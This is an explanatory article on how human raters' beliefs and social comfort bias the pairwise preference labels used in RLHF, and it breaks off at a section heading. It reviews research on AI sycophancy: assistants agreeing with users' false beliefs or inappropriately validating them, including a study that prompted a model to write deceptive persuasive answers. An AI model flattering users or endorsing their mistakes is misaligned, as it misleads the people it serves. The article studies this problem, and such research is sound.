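# Bias in human preference labels: how raters' beliefs and social comfort distort pairwise comparisons

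## What is a preference comparison, and how can a rater bias it?

In a preference comparison, a person reads two answers to the same message and records which one is better. Companies that build AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude collect many of these judgements to train them. The person is called a rater, the message is a prompt, and a collection of prompts with their answers and the raters' choices is a preference dataset. Researchers worry that raters sometimes mark an answer as better because it agrees with the user, even when the user is wrong, and that the assistant then learns to agree with users too.

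Developers turned to comparisons because much of what makes an answer good is hard to write down as a rule. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. There is no answer key for the poems, but a reader can still pick the better one. People also find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. But developers also use comparisons for questions that have right answers, and on those a rater can pick the wrong one.

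### One comparison from start to finish

Suppose a user tells an assistant that going out in the cold with wet hair causes colds. She says she did this on Tuesday and now has a sore throat, and she asks what to do. The assistant produces two answers. Answer A agrees that the chill caused her cold and tells her to rest, drink plenty of fluids and dry her hair next time. Answer B also recommends rest and fluids, but it explains that viruses cause colds and that she probably caught one from another person. A comparison in which one answer agrees with a false belief and the other corrects it is a mixed pair.

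B is right about the medicine. Mayo Clinic's *Myths about catching a cold* answers no to the wet-hair question, and Cleveland Clinic's *Can Wet Hair Actually Make You Sick?* adds that a microorganism such as a virus has to be involved. The research review *Common cold* (Eccles, 2023) lists wet hair among the folk beliefs and reports experiments in which chilling volunteers and exposing them to cold viruses showed no effect of chilling on infection. But it also describes a hypothesis that chilling could bring on symptoms in someone who already has an unnoticed infection. So the best version of B would claim only that wet hair cannot cause a cold without a virus. A rater with two minutes for the task may know none of this, and may well have heard the warning about wet hair from a parent.

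The rater reads answers A and B side by side and chooses one. Some interfaces offer only those two choices, while others offer a scale of five or eight steps from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Most of that detail disappears before training. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic dropped the comparisons in which the rater had only the weakest preference and treated the rest as wins of equal weight. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI had raters rank four to nine answers per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. Either way, the training record holds the prompt, the two answers and the winner, but not the reason for the choice. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer is only better than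 the alternative on the screen, and both may be wrong.

Developers then train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer to any prompt a single score. The usual way to connect scores with choices is the Bradley–Terry rule. In words: the further A's score lies above B's, the more probable it is that a rater picks A, and equal scores mean a coin toss. As a formula, with $r_A$ and $r_B$ for the scores,

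$$P(\text{rater prefers } A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to both scores changes nothing.

Suppose a hundred raters see the wet-hair pair, and 60 of them choose A. Training starts with equal scores, so the reward model gives A a probability of 50%. The penalty for each label is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. Raising A's score lowers the penalty on the 60 labels for A and increases it on the 40 labels for B. The total penalty is smallest when the model gives A a probability of 60%, which happens when A's score exceeds B's by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. The false answer now has the higher score. The fitting still worked correctly, because the reward model's task was to predict the raters' choices, and its probability for A matches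 the share of raters who chose it.

A real dataset spreads its labels over many prompts (Ouyang and colleagues trained their reward model on about 33,000), and the reward model has to learn patterns that hold across prompts. If raters often prefer the agreeing answer, on wet hair and on many other topics, the model can learn agreement itself as a pattern.

In the last step, the assistant writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues added a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with. The whole sequence is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Training against a score that favours agreement can make an assistant agree with more false beliefs than it did before. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works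 out the mechanism mathematically.

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert places it between instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, and reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. AI models now supply many of the preference labels that once came from people, but according to Lambert, the leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

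### Who the raters are, and what they have to decide

Many raters are paid contractors. Ouyang and colleagues screened and hired about 40 through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Bai and colleagues recruited mostly through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and at one stage roughly 20 workers had produced about 80% of the data. Other projects recruit more widely. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), for example, drew on 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Ordinary users also act as raters when a chatbot shows them two replies and asks which they prefer.

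Studies of "human preference" ask raters different questions. Some ask which answer the rater likes. *Cultivating Pluralism* told its raters to rely "solely on your own opinion and personal preferences", and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked participants which answer they would prefer to receive. Others ask which answer is more helpful. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) asked raters to "determine which response is more helpful", and Bai and colleagues asked for the more "helpful and honest" answer but largely left raters to decide what helpfulness meant. They told raters that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to do much fact-checking.

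Raters may also have to work out what somebody else would want. Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to infer the intention of the person who wrote the prompt. They had raters put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness when labeling training data, but truthfulness above helpfulness for most tasks in the final evaluations. Their written instructions included the example of a question built on a false premise, which a good answer refutes. In the same instructions, they asked raters to decide borderline cases by which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant, which is close to asking what the raters like.

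The wording of the question can change how a rater labels the wet-hair pair. A rater who knows that viruses cause colds might sincerely pick B as the more truthful answer and A as the one this particular user would enjoy reading. If raters are asked which answer the user would enjoy, choosing A is correct, but a developer who later treats that label as a judgment of quality is making a mistake. This is a problem of validity, which is whether a label measures what people take it to measure.

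Comparisons also differ in who wrote the prompt. In author-coupled labelling, the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. For example, Bai and colleagues had raters type a message, choose between two replies, and continue the conversation from there. In independent labelling, someone else judges the answers. Ouyang and colleagues came close to fully independent labelling, since OpenAI's customers wrote about four-fifths of the prompts used to train the reward model and the contractors wrote the rest.

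A message's author knows what it meant, whereas a stranger has to guess, and Ouyang and colleagues concede that the guess may differ from what the user intended. Author-coupled labelling also suits long conversations, because the next message has to come from someone who is present. But the person who wrote the wet-hair message holds the belief that B corrects, so she is rating a response that tells her she is mistaken. Lambert lists as an open question, inspired by John Schulman (one of Ouyang's co-authors), whether different people should write the messages and rate the responses in order to avoid sycophancy. Separating the jobs removes the author's personal stake, but a stranger may have grown up with the same folk belief.

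### Sycophancy and warranted agreement

Sycophancy means agreeing with or validating a user when the facts or the situation call for correction or qualification. Agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophantic, nor is acknowledging a preference or an experience that deserves it. For example, an assistant can sympathise if the user with the sore throat writes that she feels miserable, and it has nothing to correct if she writes that she hates going out with wet hair because it is uncomfortable.

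Researchers define sycophancy slightly differently. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, use the word for a model that seeks human approval in unwanted ways, which leaves open what counts as unwanted. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose a test with three necessary conditions: the user gives a cue, such as a stated belief; the answer shifts towards that cue; and the shift reduces truthfulness, scrutiny of assumptions or needed correction. Answer A meets all three. An assistant that sympathises with a user's sore throat meets only the first two. If a user with no stated view asks what causes colds and the assistant blames wet hair, that is an ordinary error, because there was no cue to shift towards.

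Shapira and colleagues use a narrower definition, which makes cases easier to count. They measure how strongly an answer endorses the user's position, whether or not the position is true, and then average this measure only over prompts in which the position is false. The position can be implicit. For example, a user who asks how long to dry her hair to avoid catching a cold implies that wet hair causes colds. This definition suits factual disputes. It is less useful for unearned praise of a weak poem, which may involve no false claim, and the test by Li and colleagues covers more of these cases.

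Under both definitions, we can't measure sycophancy just by counting how often an assistant agrees. Suppose users state a belief in each of 100 prompts, and 80 of the beliefs are true and 20 are false. One assistant agrees with all the true beliefs and corrects all the false ones. Another agrees with 60 of the true beliefs, wrongly disputes the other 20, and goes along with every false one. Both agree 80 times, but only the second is sycophantic, and it is sycophantic every time a user is wrong. Counting raters' choices has the same problem, because a preference for agreeing answers may only reflect that users are usually right.

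Counting agreement can also miss sycophancy. An answer to the user who thinks wet hair causes colds might just recommend a good hairdryer. It never says she is right, but it accepts her premise and leaves her believing it. Li and colleagues count this as sycophancy when the answer should have corrected her.

### Two reasons for the same label

One suspected reason a rater would choose A is self-agreement, the tendency to favour the answer that matches the rater's own belief. A rater who has always dried her hair before going out in winter will think A is correct and B contains a mistake. She may be following her instructions carefully, and if they tell her to reward the truth, she believes she is doing so.

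Social comfort can also bias a rater, who may favour the answer that feels supportive or spares embarrassment, whatever the rater believes. This rater knows about viruses, but B opens by telling someone with a sore throat that she is wrong, and A doesn't. Linguists and sociologists use the word "face" for the self-image a person wants others to uphold in conversation. B threatens the user's face, and the rater may feel uncomfortable on her behalf. In author-coupled labelling, the rater is also the user, so B threatens the rater's own face.

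Both raters click A, so their records are identical and a reward model trained on them cannot distinguish the two cases. The difference matters because it affects which fix would work. Access to a medical reference might change the choice of the first rater, who thinks B is false, but the second rater already knows the facts. She might choose a more tactful version of B, though the first rater would still think it false.

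To separate the two causes, a researcher needs to know what the rater believes and to have cases in which the rater and user disagree. The wet-hair example yields four combinations of rater and user beliefs, and in each, one answer agrees with the user and the other contradicts her.

| The user writes that wet hair | The rater believes that wet hair | Self-agreement favours | Social comfort favours |
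|---|---|---|---|
| causes colds | causes colds | the agreeing answer | the agreeing answer |
| causes colds | does not cause colds | the contradicting answer | the agreeing answer |
| does not cause colds | causes colds | the contradicting answer | the agreeing answer |
| does not cause colds | does not cause colds | the agreeing answer | the agreeing answer |

When the rater and user share a belief, true or false, self-agreement and social comfort predict the same choice, so the label doesn't show which one caused it. When their beliefs differ, the two tendencies predict opposite choices. If raters who know that viruses cause colds still choose A, self-agreement cannot be the explanation. The case where the user is right and the rater is wrong is equally informative but easier to overlook. Self-agreement then favours the false answer that contradicts the user, while social comfort favours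 the true answer that agrees with her. Someone auditing the data for errors would not flag a choice of the true answer.

Author-coupled labelling makes this test almost impossible, because the rater and the user are the same person and their beliefs always match unless she is writing in a role. The obvious alternative is to vary the tone. The researcher keeps B's facts fixed and writes one version that bluntly calls the belief a myth and another that first acknowledges how common it is. If B wins more often with the gentle wording, social comfort is the likelier cause. But a gentle correction may also be more convincing, so the researcher would want to ask what the rater believes before and after the comparison.

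Some raters choose A for reasons other than self-agreement or social comfort. A rater in a hurry may miss the disagreement and pick the longer answer, or the one with the better opening. Lambert names length, formatting and the first words of an answer as known influences on preference labels. A fair test of either bias therefore needs two answers that match on all of these and differ only in whether they tell the user she is wrong.

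## Do preference datasets favour answers that agree with the user?

Few pairs in existing preference datasets match that closely, but the datasets contain many thousands of real choices. Three research teams have tested whether these choices favour answers that agree with the user, and all three found that they do. The tendency is mostly modest, and its size depends on the dataset and the kind of claim the user makes. It is harder to say how much of it is sycophancy.

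### Agreement as one feature among many

Much of the debate starts from a 2023 analysis by Sharma and colleagues. They used the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF ("helpful and harmless"), a dataset Anthropic released from work by Bai and colleagues. The raters had typed the messages themselves, so this was author-coupled labelling. Sharma and colleagues drew 15,000 pairs at random and had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as politeness, structure and truthfulness, with ties allowed. Two of the features concerned agreement with the user. For these, GPT-4 judged which answer better matched the user's stated preferences, biases and beliefs, and which better matched those the user had only implied.

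Each feature then has a value for each pair: +1 if answer A has more of it, −1 if B does, and 0 for a tie. A logistic regression predicts the rater's choice from these values:

$$P(\text{rater prefers } A)=\sigma\left(\alpha_1\phi_1+\alpha_2\phi_2+\dots+\alpha_{23}\phi_{23}\right)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the value of feature $i$, $\alpha_i$ is its regression weight, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry rule. The weighted sum replaces the difference between two reward scores, but a reader can see which features went into it. The Bayesian regression started by assuming that every weight was near zero and equally likely to be positive or negative, then updated the weights using the labels. This gives a range of plausible values for each weight, which shows how certain the estimate is.

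The regression used 23 readable features and predicted the rater's choice on 71.3% of the pairs held back for testing. A 52-billion-parameter reward model, trained on the same data with access to the full text, predicted it about 72% of the time.

With all other features tied, a single feature raised an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 56% at most. Agreement with the user was among the strongest features. Sharma and colleagues refitted the regression six times, leaving out a different sixth of the data each time, and also tried dropping individual features. Agreement stayed near the top throughout, although an authoritative tone sometimes ranked higher. The ranking is harder to interpret because the published figure combines the weights for stated and implied views, which were too entangled to interpret separately, but shows every other feature on its own.

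Raters also rewarded truthfulness, which partly offsets the reward for agreement when one answer agrees with the user and the other is more truthful. For illustration, suppose agreement has a weight of 0.24, which by itself gives a 56% chance of winning, and truthfulness has a weight of 0.16, which by itself gives 54%. On the wet-hair pair, answer A gains 0.24 for agreeing with the user and loses 0.16 for being less truthful, for a net 0.08, so it wins about 52% of the time. A dataset can therefore clearly favour agreement overall and still be close to neutral on the pairs where agreement is a mistake.

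The larger problem is that "agreement" in this regression includes justified agreement. If a user says she is vegetarian and asks for a dinner recipe, the answer without meat matches her stated preference better, and a rater who chooses it has noticed what she asked for. Under GPT-4's two questions, this choice falls into the same category as choosing answer A in the wet-hair case.

The regression also has only one weight for agreement across all prompts, so it can't show whether raters favour agreement less when the user is wrong. Suppose one answer agrees with the user more than the other in each of 1,000 pairs. Agreement is warranted in 900 pairs, and the user is wrong in the other 100. If raters choose the agreeing answer 57% of the time in the first group and 47% in the second, it wins 560 times. It also wins 560 times if they choose it 56% of the time in both groups, but then they reward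 agreement just as much when the user is wrong, whereas raters in the first case lean slightly against sycophancy.

Including truthfulness as a feature only partly helps with this. Its weight is also a single average over every pair in which one answer was more accurate, including pairs where the user had expressed no view. Testing whether raters treat mistaken users differently would require an extra regression term that applies only when the user is wrong, and therefore a label for whether the user's belief is true. None of the features supplies that label. GPT-4 also judged truthfulness without a reference answer, so wherever it made the same mistake as the user, it could have marked the agreeing answer as more truthful. Sharma and colleagues checked its labels by hand, judged them good, and got similar results when Claude 2 did the labelling. The next section covers their separate experiment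 on known misconceptions, which tests mistaken users directly.

### Warmth and hedging in personal advice

People who ask for personal advice often state no belief that anyone could check. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for sycophancy in social situations, addresses these cases. It counts an answer as socially sycophantic if it does too much to protect the user's face, or self-image, by affirming the user or avoiding a challenge. Three of its measures can be applied to a preference dataset. Validation means that the answer affirms the user's feelings or perspective. Indirectness means that it offers suggestions instead of clear guidance. Framing means that it works within the user's assumptions without questioning them. GPT-4o marked each answer yes or no on each measure, and it matched the majority view of three human experts on 83% to 88% of the examples they checked.

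Cheng and colleagues then compared preferred answers with rejected ones. They used personal-advice queries from three collections (PRISM, UltraFeedback and LMSys) and 10,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, split evenly between its helpful and harmless parts. Each cell of the table gives the share of preferred answers that showed the behaviour, followed by the share of rejected answers that did.

| Data | Validation | Indirectness | Accepting the framing |
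|---|---|---|---|
| Advice queries | 38% / 33% | 58% / 54% | 18% / 19% |
| HH-RLHF, both halves | 5% / 4% | 47% / 41% | 55% / 55% |
| HH-RLHF, helpful half | 4% / 4% | 45% / 51% | 79% / 60% |
| HH-RLHF, harmless half | 6% / 4% | 49% / 31% | 31% / 49% |

On the advice queries, preferred answers were about five points more validating and about four points more indirect than rejected answers. The two groups did not differ significantly on framing, the measure closest to accepting a false premise, so this result gives little support to the idea that raters favour answers that go along with a user's mistakes.

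HH-RLHF as a whole shows the same pattern, but its two halves do not. In the harmless half, preferred answers were much more indirect than rejected ones and accepted the user's framing much less often, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to the many refusals there. In the helpful half, which Sharma and colleagues had studied, preferred answers were more direct and accepted the framing far more often. The opposite differences in framing cancel out when the halves are combined, so the rates for the whole dataset are equal.

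The 19-point difference on framing in the helpful half is weaker evidence of sycophancy than it looks, because these prompts are a random sample of requests and most requests contain nothing to challenge. If a user asks how to bake bread, an answer that gives a recipe accepts the framing. An answer that asks why she wants to bake bread would count as less sycophantic, but few raters would choose it.

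Not all of the advice queries carry human labels either. UltraFeedback, which contributes only 99 queries, is described in its title as "scaled AI feedback", so its scores came from a model and are not direct evidence about raters. PRISM, which records people's ratings of answers in their own conversations with chatbots, contributes 946. For both datasets, Cheng and colleagues compared the highest-scoring answer to a prompt with the lowest-scoring one, which gives a sharper contrast than a typical training pair. They describe no such rule for the 359 queries from LMSys, a collection of logged chats, so it is unclear whose preferences those pairs reflect. (The paper's text gives a total of 1,445 queries, but the counts in its appendix add up to 1,404.) *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, reported the same result for advice queries and did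 not include HH-RLHF.

*Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) also found a difference in tone in two of these datasets, PRISM and UltraFeedback. Preferred answers were more positive than rejected ones in both, and the gap was larger in PRISM, where people gave the ratings. But an answer can be positive in tone and still disagree with the user.

In *FIGS*, a rival benchmark, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) argue that ELEPHANT treats acknowledging feelings as a form of sycophancy, so that appropriate warmth counts as a failure. Their example is a user who believes the earth is flat and has just been humiliated by friends for saying so. A good answer would say firmly that the earth is round and also sympathise with the user about the humiliation. Pulipaka and colleagues therefore score separately whether the answer follows the evidence and whether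 it responds properly to what the user shared. They warn that developers who train against a combined score could produce assistants that are accurate but cold.

The instructions that Cheng and colleagues gave GPT-4o support this. They list phrases such as "I'm sorry to hear this" as signs of validation, and "You might want to try" as a sign of indirectness. A version of answer B could say it is sorry the user feels miserable, explain that a virus caused her cold, and say she might want to rest. It would correct her completely, yet it would probably count as sycophantic on two of the three measures.

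Cheng and colleagues accept that the right amount of affirmation depends on the situation, but they argue that nobody can tell from a single conversation whether a model affirms too much, so researchers have to look at rates over many answers. For most of their benchmark, they can compare those rates with a baseline, such as human replies to the same question or a Reddit forum's consensus that the poster had behaved badly. The analysis of preference datasets has no such baseline, so it shows that raters somewhat favoured warm and tentative answers to advice queries, but not how often the warmth was out of place.

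### Checking whether the user was right

Neither analysis includes a record of whether the user deserved agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) added one in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta. They audited HH-RLHF and two newer datasets, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena is a public website where anyone can type a message, read two answers, usually from different models, and vote for one. In Community Alignment, introduced in *Cultivating Pluralism*, people in five countries chose among four answers. The researchers sampled up to 50,000 examples from each dataset and kept those in which the user had made at least one claim, which left about 18,000 from HH-RLHF, 13,000 from Chatbot Arena and 11,000 from Community Alignment.

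A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, did the grading in two steps. It first listed the user's claims and labelled each one as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported (no solid evidence), contested (experts disagree), a matter of religion or values, or unverifiable (such as "my boss yelled at me today"). It also recorded how open the user seemed to disagreement and how much harm a wrong answer could do.

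In the second step, the grader classified each answer's treatment of the claims as strong challenge (0), soft challenge (1), clarifying questions (2), neutral (3), omission (4), implicit validation (5) or explicit validation (6). The claim that wet hair causes colds would presumably count as invalid, so answer A would score 6 and B would score 0 or 1. The answer that only recommended a hairdryer would score about 5. The grader also flagged answers for inappropriate agreement if they failed to challenge a claim that called for correction. Sympathy alone didn't trigger the flag, so this method largely avoids the objection to ELEPHANT.

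Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked the grader's flag against human judgment twice. First, three members of the team labelled 299 answers and discussed their disagreements. The grader matched their majority view on 275, or 92%. It was stricter on the other 24, flagging answers that the majority had accepted. Then five experts agreed on labels for 99 further examples, and the grader matched 92 of them.

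These checks support the flag more than the seven-step scale, on which the main results depend. Most errors in the second check were between neighbouring steps, such as implicit and explicit validation, but one such error can change which of two answers counts as more agreeable. When the team had two other models regrade many of the HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena pairs, any two graders gave the same verdict (A more agreeable, B more agreeable, or a tie) on only 54% to 61% of them. Random errors like these tend to shrink the measured difference between preferred and rejected answers, so the true difference could be larger. A grader that scored polished writing as agreement would instead inflate the measured difference.

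### The overall gap, and the many ties

For every pair, the team asked whether the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other, less agreeable, or equally so. The gap is the percentage of pairs in which it was more agreeable minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable. The last column, a further calculation from their figures, excludes pairs with equally agreeable answers and gives the share of the rest in which the more agreeable answer won.

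| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Tie | Preferred answer less agreeable | Gap | Share won by the more agreeable answer, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

All three graders found a positive gap in all three datasets, and the gap was always smallest in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the gaps weak and point out that ties, where both answers agree with the user equally, were the most common result. But ties can't show whether raters prefer agreement, and they don't train a reward model to prefer it. When ties are excluded, HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena both lean noticeably towards agreement, with the more agreeable answer winning about three times in five.

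The Meta team also did not adjust these comparisons for an answer's length, accuracy or style, whereas Sharma and colleagues tried to control for 22 other features. In Chatbot Arena, the two answers usually come from different models, and the better model may also be the more agreeable one.

### Does the gap remain when the user is wrong?

If raters reward agreement only when the user's claims are valid, the gap should disappear for invalid claims. The team split the pairs by subject and by whether the user's claims were valid, and reported some of the results.

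| Type of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |

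In HH-RLHF, the gap is much smaller for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones, as expected if raters mostly reward warranted agreement. Chatbot Arena shows the reverse, and its largest gap in the table, +23.4 points, is for invalid moral claims. An agreeing answer to such a claim might tell a user that he treated his girlfriend fairly when he did not. In Community Alignment, the gap for these claims is −2.3 points, so raters chose the less agreeable answer slightly more often.

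Some of these figures may be unreliable. The team reported any group with more than 100 comparisons. With 100 comparisons, half of them ties, the margin of error is about plus or minus 14 points, so a small group could easily produce +3.4 or −2.3 by chance. The labels are also coarse. Users made more than two claims per example on average, and an example could have several subjects, but the grader gave each example the validity of its worst claim. A message with a false factual claim and a reasonable moral one could therefore be counted in the group for invalid moral claims.

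The table also has no row for false factual claims, the group that would contain the wet-hair message. A closer result covers invalid claims of any kind from users who seemed open to correction. The gap for these was −3.5 points in Chatbot Arena, +4.1 in Community Alignment and +6.7 in HH-RLHF, so Chatbot Arena had the best result here despite having the worst on moral claims. Raters generally favoured agreement more when the user sounded defensive or treated the matter as settled. For valid claims in Chatbot Arena, the gap was +21.8 points with such users and +13.4 with open ones.

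The second result comes from the American raters in Community Alignment. Their gap was +10.1 points for invalid factual claims and +3.4 for valid ones. If raters were mainly rewarding users for being right, the gap would be larger for valid claims. The +10.1 figure comes from only 375 pairs and has a rough 95% range of +3 to +17 points. The real uncertainty is larger, because each choice among four answers produces three pairs that are not independent. Still, the result is a reason not to treat Community Alignment as free of the problem.

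The grader's flag for inappropriate agreement, which marks answers that should have corrected the user, gives a more direct measure. Preferred answers received the flag slightly more often than rejected ones, by 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues read these small gaps as evidence against the simple story that raters teach models to flatter. But the gap in HH-RLHF is small mostly because the two answers rarely differed on the flag. In at least 80% of pairs in every dataset, the grader flagged both answers or neither. In the HH-RLHF pairs where it flagged exactly one, raters preferred the flagged answer 58% of the time, almost the same as the 59% for agreeable answers in general. The equivalent figures were 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment.

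Raters also had a good reason to favour agreement, because some answers wrongly challenged the user, which the grader also flagged. When exactly one answer in a pair wrongly pushed back, it won only about a quarter of the time in Chatbot Arena and about 40% of the time in HH-RLHF and Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena voters therefore punished unwarranted correction much more than they rewarded unwarranted agreement. A reward model trained on these votes could learn to penalise contradiction even when the user is wrong. The Meta team raise a similar worry about datasets full of valid claims, where raters reward agreement for good reasons and the model learns to link agreement with reward in general. They did not test this by training models on these labels, although they did train a small model against automated judges.

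### Why the datasets might differ

Raters in the two datasets had different stakes in the answers. Chatbot Arena voters bring their own questions, and someone who describes a real quarrel may enjoy hearing that they were right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the HH-RLHF raters as crowdworkers playing a user, and a worker who makes up a quarrel for a task has less reason to mind being told they were wrong. This would fit the gaps on invalid moral claims, which were +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and +3.4 in HH-RLHF.

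The instructions differed too. Bai and colleagues asked for the more helpful and honest answer, which gives raters some reason to reward a correction. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Chatbot Arena voters choose what they like, while Community Alignment, a dataset designed to study differences in values, may make raters more reflective. However, *Cultivating Pluralism* told the Community Alignment raters to rely only on their own opinions and preferences. If asking people what they personally like encourages sycophancy, Community Alignment should have had a large gap, but it had the smallest.

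The datasets also contained different kinds of messages. About 92% of the HH-RLHF examples involved factual claims, compared with 59% in Community Alignment. Users' views of themselves came up in 37% of the Community Alignment examples and 13% of those in HH-RLHF. Chatbot Arena had more invalid claims than HH-RLHF and many more users who seemed closed to disagreement. Subject matter might also explain why the gap changed in opposite directions as the possible harm of a wrong answer rose from low to high. It grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena and shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. If the HH-RLHF sample included the harmless half, many of its high-stakes messages may have been dangerous requests, where raters tend to prefer a refusal. The team did not report the two halves separately.

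Finally, the raters chose from different sets of answers. The four answers in Community Alignment were often equally agreeable, but this only partly explains why its gap is small, because the gap is nearly zero even among pairs that were not ties. Language does not seem to be the reason, since the gap was +0.7 points in the English examples alone.

The audit can't show which of these differences matters, because raters, instructions, messages and answers all change together from one dataset to the next, and three datasets are too few to separate their effects statistically. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend more representative groups of raters and more varied answers, and Community Alignment's results make it plausible that this would help. (Three of the researchers, Sheynin, Milli and Nickel, helped create that dataset.) Researchers could test the effect of instructions directly by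 randomly assigning raters to different instructions for the same set of pairs and comparing their choices.

Nor did anyone ask the raters what they believed, so nobody can tell from these votes whether self-agreement or social comfort lay behind them.

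## Do raters who share the user's mistake reward answers that repeat it?

A rater who prefers answer A in the wet-hair pair may believe that wet hair causes colds, know that viruses do, or not know the cause. Only a rater who believes wet hair causes colds can be choosing A because it agrees with them. So when researchers find that raters choose false answers, they still have to determine whether the raters believed those answers and chose them for that reason.

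A rater who knows about viruses should choose B, unless she puts the user's comfort first or finds A much better written. A rater who doesn't know must rely on other signs, such as which answer sounds more confident or gives more detail. If the answers are equal on those, she will pick each about half the time. A rater who believes the falsehood will usually pick A.

Ignorance and false belief produce different voting patterns across many raters. If raters simply don't know the facts, they choose the answer with more appealing writing, whether or not it is true. If most of them believe the falsehood, the false answer keeps winning even when a researcher matches the answers for style, and collecting more votes only makes the wrong verdict look more certain. Real raters don't fall neatly into these groups, since someone may lean only slightly towards the false belief and may change her mind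 while reading the answers.

### The misconception experiment

Sharma and colleagues ran an experiment that closely resembles the wet-hair pair, and their list of 266 misconceptions includes the wet-hair claim. They took about 75 of the misconceptions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, and about 50 from *Maintenance Phase*, a podcast that debunks health and diet claims. GPT-4 proposed the rest, and one of the researchers checked them using web searches and GPT-4.

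The misconceptions fall into eight levels of difficulty, based on asking another model, Claude 2, whether each claim was true. The more probability Claude 2 gave to "true", the harder the level. The easiest level includes the claims that climate change is a hoax and that sound can travel through a vacuum. The hardest includes the claims that Georgia grows the most peaches in the United States and that it is dangerous to wake a sleepwalker. The claim about wet hair is in the second-easiest level.

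In each comparison, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. One answer argued that the user was right, and the other explained why the user was wrong. Five crowdworkers had to choose the better answer in each pair, which gave 1,330 choices. They saw only the prompt and the two answers. The researchers wanted to know how well people can judge answers on subjects they are not experts in, so they told the crowdworkers not to look anything up.

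The raters tended to prefer the correction, but they did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Sharma and colleagues give the rates for people only in a graph, and their text says no more than that people chose the agreeing answer "a non-negligible fraction of the time". (The 45% they report for the hardest misconceptions is how often a reward model preferred the agreeing answer.)

Raters may produce this trend by preferring answers that match their own beliefs, since harder misconceptions presumably have more believers. But raters who don't know the answer would produce the same trend. Most adults have learned that climate change is real, while few have reason to know which state grows the most peaches. A rater with no view on peaches can still be persuaded by a well-written answer that wrongly names Georgia.

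The difficulty scale can't settle this because it is based on Claude 2's probability estimates, not on people's beliefs. Claude 2 gave 76% of the misconceptions less than a 1% chance of being true. The eight levels are roughly equal in size, so about six of them contain only these claims. Sharma and colleagues call the scale an imperfect proxy for how likely a person is to believe a claim. They defend it by noting that people chose the correction less often at the harder levels. That is a fair check on whether the levels reflect difficulty, but nobody separately measured how many people believed each claim.

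The two answers were also produced differently. To write the agreeing answers, the researchers told a model that its goal was to deceive people with subtle, convincing arguments, then generated 4,096 answers and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. For the corrections, they asked the same model to refute the belief, and they describe no such selection. Raters therefore often compared an exceptionally persuasive falsehood with an ordinary explanation. This suited the researchers' aim of imitating what a very capable but sycophantic model might write, but it makes the results a poor guide to how often raters prefer the agreeing answers that assistants normally produce. It may also have strengthened the trend, because a convincing case is probably easier to write for a claim that is nearly true.

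A few of the hardest "misconceptions" are debatable too, including the claims that processed food has made people's diets worse and that we are in a sleep loss epidemic. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some statements on the list may be true. A rater who chose the answer that agreed with the user on one of these may have been right.

Sharma and colleagues deliberately used independent raters rather than the users who held the misconceptions, expecting this to make the feedback more reliable. But they did not ask the raters what they believed, so we cannot tell whether those who chose the false answer already held the misconception, had no opinion, or believed the truth until a persuasive paragraph changed their minds. They also did not show the same pairs after a neutral question, such as "Which state grows the most peaches?" If raters chose the false answer just as often there, its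 agreement with the user could not be the reason.

### False answers can win votes without any believers

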